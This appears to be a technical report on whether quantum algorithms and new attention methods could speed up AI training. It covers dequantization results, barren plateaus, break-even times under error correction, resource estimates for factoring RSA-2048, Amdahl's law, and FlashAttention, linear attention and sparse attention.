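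Chia, Gilyén and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning*, extended this approach to most quantum learning algorithms for low-rank data. Their main tool is a version of the inner-product estimate for whole matrices. Suppose A and B both have m rows. The product of A's transpose with B is a sum of m simple matrices, each made from one row of A and the matching row of B. Chia and colleagues draw s of these, with probabilities proportional to the squared lengths of A's rows, and average them after rescaling. The typical error is at most

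‖A‖_F · ‖B‖_F / √s

where ‖A‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of A. When each matrix has only one column, this is exactly the inner-product estimate.

A classical program can repeat this step to approximate many functions of a low-rank matrix, including a form of inverse, in time that does not depend on the matrix's size. Quantum singular value transformation, a general method that covers essentially all known quantum techniques for linear algebra, also applies functions to singular values. Chia and colleagues could therefore match many quantum algorithms at once, including those for clustering, finding the main directions of variation in data (principal component analysis), classifying items with support vector machines and solving low-rank linear systems.

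All these results allow a polynomial slowdown, which can be enormous. Aaronson reported in July 2018 that the first bound on the running time of Tang's algorithm involved exponents of 33 and 24, which later work reduced. In the table, ε is the permitted error and K is a limit on the rank, equal to (‖A‖_F/σ)², where σ is the threshold for singular values. The figures ignore constants and some smaller factors.

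| Bound for recommendations | Growth | Steps for K = 10 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tang, version of May 2019 | K^12/ε^12 | 10^24 |
| Chia and colleagues, largest singular value close to σ | K^3/ε^6 | 10^9 |
| Chia and colleagues, largest singular value three times σ | 3^10 · K^3/ε^6 | about 6 × 10^13 |

A classical system that has already stored ten patterns for a million products needs only about 10 million steps per recommendation. The comparison is a little unfair to the sampling methods, because their totals include finding the patterns, which a shop could do once for many customers. Even so, proving that a method's running time doesn't depend on the number of products is no help if the method takes longer than going through all of them.

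Other tasks have worse bounds. For semidefinite programs, which generalise linear programs, Chia and colleagues reduced the dependence on error from 1/ε^92 to 1/ε^46. With an error of 10%, that factor alone is still 10^46.

### When the samples are slightly wrong

If the input state of a quantum algorithm is slightly wrong, the output is wrong by at most the same amount. Tang's method seemed to lack this robustness because the classical inner-product estimate divides by xᵢ. Suppose the third entry of x is 0.001 instead of 1. Drawing that entry gives an estimate of about 48,000, which is harmless if it happens only once in 24 million draws. But if a faulty sampler draws it 1% of the time, it adds about 480 to an average that should be 28.

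Le Gall (2023), in *Robust Dequantization of the Quantum Singular Value Transformation and Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, investigated whether this weakness could bring back a quantum advantage. Le Gall developed versions of the classical techniques that work when the sampling probabilities are off by a total of up to ε. With such access to only one of two matrices, the estimate of their product has an error of at most

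(2√(2ε) + ξ) · ‖X‖_F · ‖Y‖_F

with high probability, where taking more samples makes ξ as small as you like. With access to both, 2ε replaces 2√(2ε). For a sampling error of 1%, the part that more samples can't remove is about 28% of ‖X‖_F·‖Y‖_F in the first case and 2% in the second. Le Gall could not find any quantum algorithm that is possible to dequantize with perfect samples but not with approximate ones.

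### Quantum algorithms that survive

Sampling works on low-rank matrices because a few rows represent the rest. An N-by-N matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere is the opposite extreme. It has N patterns of equal size, so K is N, and a sample of 1,000 rows contains no information about the others. With a billion rows, the K^3 in the best bound above would be 10^27.

Quantum algorithms that load such a matrix from QRAM have a similar problem, since their running time also grows with ‖A‖_F. HHL and related algorithms avoid it for sparse matrices because their running time depends on the number of nonzero entries per row rather than ‖A‖_F. Chia and colleagues say their techniques do not remove these speedups, which fits the earlier evidence that HHL's speedup is real for some systems.

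Classical methods can still match some of the easier sparse cases. If a matrix has s nonzero entries per row, multiplying a vector by it makes each new entry depend on s old ones. After d multiplications, each entry depends on up to s^d of the original entries, however large the matrix is. In Le Gall's comparison, a classical algorithm takes about s^d steps to apply a polynomial of degree d, while a quantum algorithm takes a number of steps polynomial in s and d. With s = 10, s^d is only 1,000 for d = 3 but 10^30 for d = 30.

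Solving a linear system requires a polynomial whose degree grows with the condition number. An exponential quantum advantage therefore needs a condition number large enough to make this classical method slow but small enough for HHL to remain fast. Chia and colleagues write that typical datasets don't have condition numbers that small.

Some other tasks resist dequantization because they mix all the entries of a vector. Tang's example is sampling from a vector's Hadamard transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. Given sample-and-query access to a vector of n entries, a classical computer needs on the order of n queries to do this. Tang writes that quantum algorithms for low-dimensional data, which had been the most practical in quantum machine learning, will probably never achieve speedups as large as Shor's.

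Dequantization also does not rule out memory savings, such as those proved for quantum oracle sketching, because Tang's tree has to store every nonzero entry.

### What happened when people ran the classical algorithms

Arrazola and colleagues tested the sampling algorithms on one artificial problem and two real data sets, and compared them with a direct calculation that decomposes the full matrix. The errors are typical relative errors in the sampling algorithms' answers.

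| Problem | Matrix | Rank | Sampling algorithm | Direct calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear system | 40,000 × 20,000 | 5 | 2,470 s | 5,193 s | 9% |
| Investment portfolio from S&P 500 shares | 475 × 475 | 475 | 114 s | 0.15 s | 74% |
| MovieLens film ratings | 611 × 9,724 | 611 | 156 s | 2.0 s | 71% |

On the film ratings, the task Tang designed the method for, sampling was 78 times slower and much less accurate. Both real matrices have full rank, and the algorithm worked with approximations of rank 10. Arrazola and colleagues conclude that the algorithms can perform well on very large matrices with a low rank and a low condition number, but that practical datasets are often sparse and high-rank.

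The test programs were written in Python and not optimized for speed, so better code would reduce the running times. But the sampling algorithm's only win was against a weak rival, a direct calculation of all the patterns in a matrix that has only five. Standard programs that calculate just the largest few patterns would have been much harder to beat, because they need only a handful of passes over the matrix.

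Of the 2,470 seconds, 1,489 went to calculating the sampling probabilities, which a company could do as the data arrive. The benefit came from the part based on the 1998 method, which sampled the rows and columns and decomposed the small matrix in 84 seconds, compared with 5,191 for the full matrix. The newer steps, which estimate the inner products and draw from the answer, took about 900 seconds, while the corresponding steps in the direct calculation took less than two. Tang's addition removes the dependence on n from the theorem, but at this size it made the program slower.

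The theoretical bounds far overestimated the running time. Arrazola and colleagues also solved artificial systems with 2^50 (about 10^15) rows, using a formula to generate entries as needed. For a matrix whose rank and condition number were both 10, the bound suggested at least 10^22 operations. The program finished in 29 hours, but the average error was more than 400%. When both were 3, it took 4.3 hours and the error was 41%.

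Dequantization removes the claim of an exponential quantum advantage, but the quantum algorithm might still be much faster than its dequantized version, because the polynomial slowdown can be so large. At the sizes people work with, though, the strongest classical rival is usually an ordinary, well-tuned linear algebra program, and the dequantized algorithms are mostly slower than such a program.

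### An objection to the comparison

Cotler, Huang and McClean (2021), in *Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks*, argue that sample-and-query access can give the classical computer too much help. For example, two vectors might each have 2^n entries of equal size, all positive except for the first entry of one vector, which is negative. A classical program with this access can look up the first entry of each vector and immediately identify the one with the negative entry. A quantum computer that receives only copies of the corresponding quantum states needs on the order of 2^n copies, or about a billion for 30 qubits, because the states are almost identical.

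The paper also reports a similar gap for vectors that are far apart. Here, one random vector contains only real numbers and the others contain complex numbers. The classical program can solve the problem with one lookup per vector, while a quantum computer given copies of the states needs on the order of 2^(n/2) copies.

These results look paradoxical because a quantum computer can run any classical program, but the two computers receive different inputs. A classical program with lookups can read any entry to any precision, whereas a measurement of |x⟩ reveals very little about any one entry. Cotler and colleagues suggest that some tasks may appear to offer no exponential quantum advantage only because classical algorithms have this stronger access. They propose giving classical algorithms the results of measurements on the states instead. Under that rule, principal component analysis has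 an exponential quantum advantage, even though Tang and others had dequantized it.

This is a good objection when the data come from a quantum experiment, because obtaining sample-and-query access to an unknown quantum state can take an exponential number of measurements. It is much weaker for data that start as an ordinary file, because whoever prepares the quantum states must already have the file and can build a classical tree from it in about one pass. Cotler and colleagues themselves write that the comparison is reasonable for classical data, and that the dequantized algorithms do not give an exponential speedup there. Since AI systems learn almost entirely from text, images and other classical data, the objection does little to restore the speedups that would matter for them.

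### Training quantum circuits

Many proposals for quantum machine learning have no proved advantage in learning speed or accuracy over classical models, so their supporters have to rely on experiments. These proposals use a quantum circuit with adjustable gate angles as a trainable model, much as engineers use a neural network. A classical computer runs the circuit many times, estimates a score from the measurements and changes the angles to improve the score.

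Training can fail as circuits get larger. In *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes*, McClean, Boixo and colleagues (2018) proved that for a broad class of random circuits, the gradient, which is the set of slopes the training program uses to adjust each angle, becomes exponentially small as the number of qubits grows. A "barren plateau" is a region where nearly every direction looks equally flat.

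A simple example shows the problem. Take n separate qubits and rotate each by its own angle θᵢ, so that it reads 0 with probability cos²(θᵢ/2). Let the score be the probability that all of them read 0:

score = cos²(θ₁/2) · cos²(θ₂/2) · … · cos²(θₙ/2)

If the angles start at random, each factor is ½ on average, so the average score is 1/2^n. With 50 qubits, it takes about 10^15 runs to see the right result once, which is more than 30 years at a million runs a second. The average squared slope for any one angle is (1/8)·(3/8)^(n−1), so a typical slope with 50 qubits is about 10^−11.

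Changing the score to the fraction of qubits that read 0 solves this problem. The slope for each angle is then −sin θᵢ/(2n), which shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, so training is easy. But each qubit contributes to the score separately, so an ordinary computer can calculate the score from n cosines, and the quantum computer is unnecessary.

In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) argue that something similar happens much more widely. Barren plateaus arise because the useful signal gets lost in the space of 2^n amplitudes. Circuits that provably avoid them usually do so by keeping the relevant part of the calculation in a space whose size grows only polynomially with n. A classical computer can often work directly in that smaller space, though it sometimes needs measurements from a quantum device before it can do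 the training by itself.

Their argument goes through the common types of circuit case by case, and they don't claim that it holds for every possible circuit. They allow for exceptions, such as a clever choice of starting angles that leads to a good solution in a landscape that is flat almost everywhere else. Bermejo, Braccia and colleagues (2024) added support in *Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks are (Effectively) Classically Simulable*, where they simulated this popular type of circuit on standard test problems with up to 1,024 qubits.

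### Benchmarks against ordinary models

The broadest experimental comparison is *Better than classical?* by Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024). They note that the choice of datasets and settings can strongly affect a benchmark's result, and that commercial interest in quantum computing makes it harder to draw reliable conclusions. They therefore tested 12 popular quantum models on six types of classification task, using 160 datasets. One task was to tell handwritten digits apart. Others used artificial data, so they could vary the number of features or the difficulty. They searched for good settings for each model and compared the results with standard neural networks and support vector machines.

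Overall, the ordinary classical models did better than the quantum ones, without being specially adapted to the tasks. Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld also removed entanglement from some of the quantum models. Entangled qubits can't be described separately, and a circuit without entanglement is easy to simulate classically. The simplified models often did as well as the originals or better, so the specifically quantum part of the models apparently contributed little on these tasks.

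The experiments were simulations on classical computers, which limited them to small circuits and datasets. They can't rule out an advantage for circuits too large to simulate. But they undermine the case for expecting that advantage based on good results on small problems, since classical models did better on those same problems.

### Replies from 2025

Later work has found exceptions to the link Cerezo and colleagues described between easy training and easy simulation. *On the Relation between Trainability and Dequantization of Variational Quantum Learning Models* (Gil-Fuster, Gyurik and colleagues, 2025) gives recipes for quantum models that are trainable but that no efficient classical algorithm can match, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. The paper doesn't show that these models are good at learning anything people want to learn.

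Another approach is to train the model on a classical computer and use a quantum computer only afterwards. Recio-Armengol, Ahmed and Bowles (2025) did this in *Train on classical, deploy on quantum* for circuits with up to 1,000 qubits. The circuits are generative models, which produce new samples that resemble the training data. A classical computer can efficiently estimate the quantities needed to train these circuits, but theorists believe it can't, in general, efficiently draw samples from the trained model. A model that is hard to sample from classically isn't necessarily more accurate, so it would still have to produce better samples than a classical generative model trained on the same data.

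*Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (2025), by Huang, Broughton and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, describes generative models that are efficient to train, have no barren plateaus and are hard to simulate classically. The team used a 68-qubit processor to learn probability distributions that are intractable for classical computers and to learn quantum circuits for simulating physical systems. Both tasks have a structure that suits a quantum computer, and the experiments did not show a similar advantage for generating text or images.

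## Pricing the slower operations of a quantum computer

A quantum algorithm that takes fewer steps than the best classical algorithm can still finish later, because each step takes much longer on a quantum computer. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report from a US research workshop, current quantum technology is unlikely ever to perform elementary operations faster than classical computers. Any advantage therefore has to come from needing fewer operations.

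### Why each operation is slow

Designers of large quantum computers often assume that one gate in 1,000 goes wrong, but factoring a number used in encryption takes billions of gates, so they need error correction. This spreads the data of one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The computer repeatedly measures parity checks, such as whether a group of qubits contains an even or odd number of 1s. The results reveal errors without revealing the data, and a classical computer uses them to work out which qubits probably went wrong.

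The distance d of an error-correcting code is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical data without triggering a check. The surface code is the best-studied code for chips whose qubits sit in a flat grid. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) uses 1,352 physical qubits for each active logical qubit at distance 25. A round of checks takes about a microsecond on a superconducting chip. Because any check can be wrong, the computer repeats them, and a logical operation usually takes about d rounds, or 25 microseconds here. A classical chip completes tens of thousands of clock cycles in that time.

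Some gates take even longer. Error-correcting codes make Clifford gates fairly easy to perform, but a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that contains only Clifford gates. A useful quantum program therefore needs other gates too, and *Fault-tolerant quantum algorithms* (Moreno Casares, 2023) treats these non-Clifford gates as the bottleneck when estimating the resources an algorithm needs. For arithmetic, the usual choice is the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit if two others are both 1. In the surface code, each Toffoli gate uses up a special quantum state that the computer has to prepare in a block of qubits called a factory. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this takes about 170 µs per gate. A similar gate on a classical chip uses a few transistors and takes well under a nanosecond.

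Factories also limit how much a quantum computer can do at once. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) assumed that each factory takes up the space of 77 logical qubits. They calculated that a machine with 10,000 logical qubits could then run only 21 ten-bit multiplications at a time.

Using several quantum computers often gives a less than proportional speedup. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, finds one item among N in about √N steps. If 100 quantum computers share the search, each has N/100 items and needs about √N/10 steps, so together they are only ten times faster than one, whereas 100 classical computers sharing a search would be 100 times faster than one.

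### The break-even time

Suppose a classical computer solves a problem by calling some routine N times, at t_c seconds per call. A quantum computer needs only N^(1/k) calls, at t_q seconds each. Grover's algorithm has k = 2, which makes it a quadratic speedup. If M is the number of quantum calls, the classical computer needs M^k calls, and the two take equally long when

M^k · t_c = M · t_q

Dividing both sides by M·t_c gives M^(k−1) = t_q/t_c. The quantum computer's running time at that point is

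T = t_q · (t_q/t_c)^(1/(k−1))

T is the crossover size expressed as a running time. The classical computer is faster on any problem that the quantum computer could finish in less than T.

For example, let t_q be 0.1 seconds, enough for about 600 Toffoli gates in a row, and let t_c be a millionth of a second. If the classical work is easy to divide, 100,000 processors reduce t_c by a factor of 100,000.

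| Speedup | Break-even with one processor | Break-even with 100,000 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (k = 2) | 2.8 hours | 32 years |
| Cubic (k = 3) | 32 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Quartic (k = 4) | 5 seconds | 3.6 minutes |

With a quadratic speedup, the break-even time T is t_q²/t_c, so doubling the time per quantum call quadruples T. An exponential speedup is much less sensitive to slow quantum calls. If the classical computer needs 2^n calls and the quantum computer needs n, the quantum computer catches up with all 100,000 processors at n = 39, after about four seconds.

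### What researchers concluded in 2020 and 2023

Babbush and colleagues at Google applied this formula to two routines. The first, a deliberately small routine of 100 Toffoli gates, takes 17 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 33 nanoseconds on a classical processor. The second is a step of simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random changes to a solution and gradually stops accepting the ones that make it worse. For a problem with 512 variables, a step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on a classical one.

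| Speedup | Cheap routine, 1,000 processors | Annealing, 1,000 processors | Annealing, 1 million processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 100 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 6.4 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 14 seconds | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Babbush and colleagues concluded that quadratic speedups would not give early error-corrected machines an advantage, while quartic ones looked much more practical. The estimate for the low-resource routine favors the quantum computer because it equates one Toffoli gate with one classical clock cycle, when many operations that take a classical processor one cycle would take thousands of Toffoli gates.

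Hoefler and colleagues made assumptions even more favorable to the quantum computer. They gave it 10,000 logical qubits, logical gates that take 10 µs and direct connections between any two qubits. They compared it with a single classical chip with as many transistors as Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. They then calculated how much work each call could contain if the quantum computer had to outperform the chip within about two weeks. A quadratic speedup allowed only 0.2 multiplications of 16-bit numbers per call, a cubic speedup about 46,000 and a quartic speedup 2.8 million.

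The limit for quadratic speedups rises to several thousand operations if the classical chip can't do any of the work in parallel. Hoefler and colleagues call this case extremely unrealistic, since most such routines are easy to parallelize.

Hoefler and colleagues also calculated a limit on data bandwidth. If each of the 10,000 qubits takes in one bit every 10 µs, the quantum computer reads 1 gigabit per second, compared with 10,000 for the A100. Reading a terabyte would take the quantum computer more than two hours and the A100 less than a second. They concluded that quantum computers would be useful for large calculations on small amounts of data. Their list of likely dead ends includes database search and many of the proposed quantum methods for training machine learning models.

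Slow arithmetic is an even bigger problem for AI training. By their figures, the quantum computer performs 10,500 16-bit operations per second and the A100 performs 195 trillion. If a quadratic speedup somehow applied to an entire training run of 10^25 operations, the quantum computer would need only about 3 × 10^12 operations, but these would take more than nine years. Ten thousand A100s running at full speed would finish the original 10^25 in about two months.

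### How far the estimates have moved

Researchers have repeatedly estimated the qubits and time needed to factor a 2,048-bit number of the kind used in RSA encryption, so these estimates are a good record of progress in error correction. In 2019, Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that this would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses newer codes that fit more logical qubits into the same hardware. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses cat qubits, in which one of the two main kinds of error is very rare, and assumes that this kind never occurs.

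| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, smaller machine | under 100,000 | a month |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, larger machine | 1 million | 8 hours |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, smaller machine | about 23,000 | 3.1 days |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, larger machine | about 611,000 | 1.25 hours |

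Estimated qubit counts have fallen much further than estimated operation times. Gidney and the cat-qubit estimate both still assume 1 µs per round of checks and a reaction time of 10 µs, the time the control system takes to respond to a measurement. Gidney's factories take about 150 µs per Toffoli gate, close to the 170 µs that Babbush and colleagues assumed. But each factory uses only about 16,000 physical qubits, compared with 148,000 in Hoefler and colleagues' design.

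Smaller factories let designers fit in more of them. Gidney's machine has six and can perform a Toffoli gate every 25 µs, nearly seven times the rate that Babbush and colleagues assumed. For a quadratic speedup, this makes the break-even time about 46 times shorter. Against 1,000 processors, it falls from 100 days to about two days for the less demanding routine and from 880 years to 19 years for annealing. More factories would help until each gate has to wait for the result of the one before. At that limit of one gate per reaction time, annealing would still take about three years to break even.

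Newer codes may not remove this limit. *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Good qLDPC Codes* (2025) describes a method in which the number of physical qubits per logical qubit stays constant as programs get longer, but the time per operation still grows with the code distance. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) estimates that a machine using such codes could factor the number with about 100,000 neutral atoms, though probably substantially more slowly.

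The conclusion about quadratic speedups has held up so far. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites later studies of Grover search and of problems used in newer encryption schemes, and likewise concludes that quadratic advantages rarely survive the overhead of error correction. Kammerlander and colleagues left quadratic speedups out of their October 2026 catalogue for the same reason.

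### What current machines can do

In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026), Proctor, Hart and colleagues ran random circuits of increasing size on several leading machines. They also estimated what two useful calculations would require if each had to finish in five days: factoring the RSA number, and finding an energy level of FeMoco, a cluster of atoms in the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia.

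| Machine or task | Operations in the largest successful circuit | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Willow | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM's ibm_boston | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum's Helios | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios with error correction | 40 | 4.9 |
| Needed for RSA-2048 | 250 million | 5,700 |
| Needed for FeMoco | 340 million | 800 |

Without error correction, current machines are roughly fast enough, but their largest circuits are about 100,000 times too small. The error-corrected version of Helios took about 0.2 seconds per operation, more than 1,000 times as long as the 170 µs in the 2020 estimate. However, the benchmark's operations aren't Toffoli gates, and Proctor and colleagues chose a simple error-correcting code over a fast one.

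Error rates have improved more clearly. According to *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026), Google stored a logical qubit in 101 physical ones with an error rate of 0.143% per round, and each increase of two in the code distance cut errors by a factor of 2.14. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, October 2026) reported a factor of 12 on Helios, and an error rate of about 0.0005% per round with 73 physical qubits.

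Gidney's factoring estimate requires an error rate of about 10^−15 per round. If the measured improvement factors stayed the same at larger distances, reaching that rate would take about 13,000 physical qubits per logical qubit for Google and about 940 for Quantinuum. This is a long extrapolation, especially for Quantinuum, whose lowest error rate comes from three failures in 29,000 runs. That experiment also covered only memory and Clifford gates.

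Helios trades speed for this accuracy. Its qubits are trapped ions, which the machine has to move around, and a round of checks takes milliseconds instead of about a microsecond. If everything else stays the same, a round that takes 1,000 times as long makes the break-even time for a quadratic speedup a million times longer.

The classical running time in the formula can also fall. On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that a 70-qubit experiment had met the criteria for quantum advantage. Researchers using classical computers soon calculated the exact probabilities of its outputs, and the experimenters posted a harder version with 64 qubits. In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) sampled from the harder version on eight graphics chips in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer,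 and their samples were more accurate. The chips also took about 21 minutes to sample from an earlier experiment, for which the original team had estimated that a classical computer would need up to 10^25 seconds.

Qiu and colleagues trace this to the experiment's error checks. The designers could add non-Clifford gates only where the gates would not disturb the checks, so nearly all of them came towards the end of the circuit, where they are easy to simulate. Other quantum experiments may not share this weakness, but the case shows how unreliable an estimate of the best classical running time can be.

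### Where large speedups remain credible

Factoring meets both of Hoefler and colleagues' conditions, because the input is only 2,048 bits and the speedup over known classical methods is far more than quartic. In practice, faster factoring would mainly break widely used encryption, which would not make an AI model more capable.

Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising applications. A quantum computer can represent interacting electrons directly, without storing their exponentially many amplitudes one by one. Moreno Casares and colleagues estimated the computing resources needed to calculate properties of battery materials. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) predicts that broad practical use in such fields will take between 10^9 and 10^12 quantum operations.

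The evidence for a quantum advantage is less complete for simulation than for factoring. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) notes that finding a system's lowest-energy state (its ground state) is believed to be hard in general even for quantum computers. Classical approximations also work well for many molecules. Kammerlander and colleagues list factoring among the problems with known examples on which a quantum computer should outperform a classical one, but say researchers still need to identify suitable hard examples for finding ground-state energies.

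Simulation could affect AI indirectly by helping researchers find better materials for chips, batteries or power equipment. Engineers would still have to make and test those materials and then build factories around them, so any gain would probably take years. It would make compute more plentiful or cheaper, but would not reduce the number of operations needed to train a model.

Simulations could also supply accurate training data for AI models that predict the properties of molecules. The data could make those models better at chemistry, but it is hard to see why it would make a general AI system better at programming or AI research. The supply would also be small at first. At five days per calculation, one quantum computer would produce 73 results a year for molecules as difficult as FeMoco, and would need about 137 years to produce 10,000.

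## Measuring how much of an AI system the speedup touches

An algorithm saves time only on the operations that use it, so to estimate what a new one would do for AI, you need to know how much of the running time those operations take. Faster simulations of molecules would leave almost all of an AI system's own work unchanged, and classical speedups can have the same limitation.

### Amdahl's law

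The computer designer Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. If a fraction f of a program's running time becomes s times faster, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here 1 − f is the time that the speedup doesn't affect, and f/s is what remains of the rest.

| Share of running time (f) | Part becomes 2 times faster | Part becomes 10 times faster | Part takes no time |
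|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

An exponential speedup for an operation that takes 5% of the running time therefore makes the whole program only about 5% faster.

You can also use the formula backwards to infer the share from a measured result. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system sped up an important matrix multiplication kernel (a small program that runs on the chip) by 23%, which cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%. If s is 1.23, the kernel's running time fell by about 19%, so it must have taken up about 0.01/0.19, or 5%, of the original training time. The estimate is rough because the 1% is rounded and could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%.

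This gain came from a better way to cut a large multiplication into pieces that suit the chip. The 48-multiplication scheme in the same announcement was a separate result.

Larger gains are possible in other companies' code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from a year later, says that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. By Amdahl's law, the changed code must have taken at least half of the running time. Klarna's code had probably received less tuning beforehand than Gemini's.

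### Why attention becomes expensive

Attention is the part of a language model where a better growth rate could matter most. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context length is the number of tokens it can take into account. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks built from many similar layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately.

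In the attention step, the model calculates three vectors for every token, called its query, key and value. It scores one token against another by taking the inner product of the first token's query and the second token's key. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each of the first token's scores and divides by their total, so the results add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The token's output is the average of all the values, using these weights. A text with n tokens has n^2 pairs to compare, so doubling its length quadruples the work.

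The rest of the layer does the same amount of work for each token, however long the text is. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* gives operation counts for a standard layer, which the 2021 paper derives from the sizes of its matrices. For a model of width d (the number of values that represent each token), each token needs:

- 8d^2 operations to produce the query, key and value and to process the output of attention
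- 16d^2 operations for the feed-forward step
- 4nd operations to calculate the scores and average the values

Attention's share is therefore 4nd/(24d^2 + 4nd), which simplifies to

n / (n + 6d)

| Context length (n) | Attention's share at d = 8,192 | Maximum speedup if attention were free |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 1.02 |
| 8,192 | 14% | 1.17 |
| 49,152 | 50% | 2 |
| 131,072 | 73% | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 21 |

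These figures are approximate. Language models compare each token only with earlier ones, so an efficient program can skip about half of the comparisons. That lowers attention's share to 8% at 8,192 tokens and 91% at a million. Many recent models use only a fraction of their feed-forward parameters for each token, which raises attention's share.

### FlashAttention

The most widely known improvement to attention didn't change its growth rate. Ordinary programs wrote the whole n-by-n table of scores to the chip's main memory, then read it back to calculate the weights. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by working on blocks small enough to stay in the chip's much faster internal memory.

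Softmax makes it difficult to compute attention one block at a time, since each weight depends on the exponentials of all the scores in its row. FlashAttention keeps two running totals for each token, one of the exponentials and one of the values multiplied by their exponentials. After the last block, it divides the second total by the first, which gives the same answer as standard attention. Training uses the scores again later, and FlashAttention recalculates them instead of storing them.

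Dao and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-2 medium, an early language model, with 1,024 tokens.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 66.6 billion | 75.2 billion |
| Data moved to and from main memory | 40.3 GB | 4.4 GB |
| Running time | 41.7 ms | 7.3 ms |

FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention in less than a fifth of the time. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that its arithmetic and memory traffic both still grow with n^2, where n is the sequence length, but that the constant for memory traffic is far smaller.

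FlashAttention also shows why counting operations can give the wrong share for Amdahl's law. Training BERT-large, another early language model, with FlashAttention was 15% faster than the previous record, using texts of 512 tokens. BERT-large has a width of 1,024, so attention accounts for only about 8% of its arithmetic. If running time were proportional to arithmetic, removing all of attention's arithmetic would have made training at most 8% faster. Other differences between the programs may explain part of the gap, but attention also took a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic because the chip spent so long waiting for data. The f in Amdahl's law should come from measured running times wherever possible.

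Researchers had already proposed many approximate attention methods with better growth rates. Dao and colleagues write that many of these were no faster than standard attention, because their designers had reduced arithmetic but ignored memory traffic. In their tests, FlashAttention was faster than all the other methods on sequences of up to 512 tokens, while some approximate methods were faster than FlashAttention beyond about 1,000.

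### Linear attention

To find the weight between two tokens, standard attention calculates the exponential of q·k, where q is one token's query and k is the other's key. It has to do this separately for every pair. Linear attention replaces the exponential with φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a function that the model applies to each vector on its own. The model can then combine all the earlier tokens into a single matrix,

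W = v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + v₂φ(k₂)ᵀ + … + vₙφ(kₙ)ᵀ

and multiply W by φ(q) to get the output, apart from a scaling factor. Each new token adds one term to W, which stays the same size. The cost per token is therefore constant, and the total cost grows in proportion to n.

The disadvantage is that W has to hold everything the model may need from the text. If φ(k) has 128 entries, W can return exact values for at most 128 unrelated keys, while standard attention keeps the key and value of every token. Newer versions use the limited space better. Kimi Delta Attention, described in *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), first calculates what W would already return for the new key, then adds only a correction to W. It also lets old information fade at a different rate for each feature.

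Many developers combine linear-attention layers with some full-attention layers. This helps preserve quality but saves less compute. If one layer in four keeps full attention, the compute used for attention can fall by at most a factor of four, and it still grows with n^2.

### Sparse attention

Sparse attention keeps softmax but applies it to only some of the earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in the autumn of 2025. A small network called an indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, and the model then applies ordinary attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. With a context of 128,000 tokens, ordinary attention skips about 98% of them.

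The compute needed for the main attention step now grows with n, but the indexer still has to score every pair of tokens. According to *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), the indexer can use more compute than the attention step it is meant to speed up. *IndexCache* (2026) proposes reusing the indexer's choices across several layers, which would reduce the indexer's compute without changing its growth rate.

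The clearest published figures come from another Chinese company, MiniMax. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, select blocks of 128 tokens instead of single ones and give formulas for the arithmetic. With the settings of their test model, the number of operations in each layer is about

full attention: 16,384·n^2

sparse attention: 512·n^2 + 67 million·n

The 512 comes from the reported saving at a million tokens. Setting the two formulas equal gives a crossover size of about 4,200 tokens.

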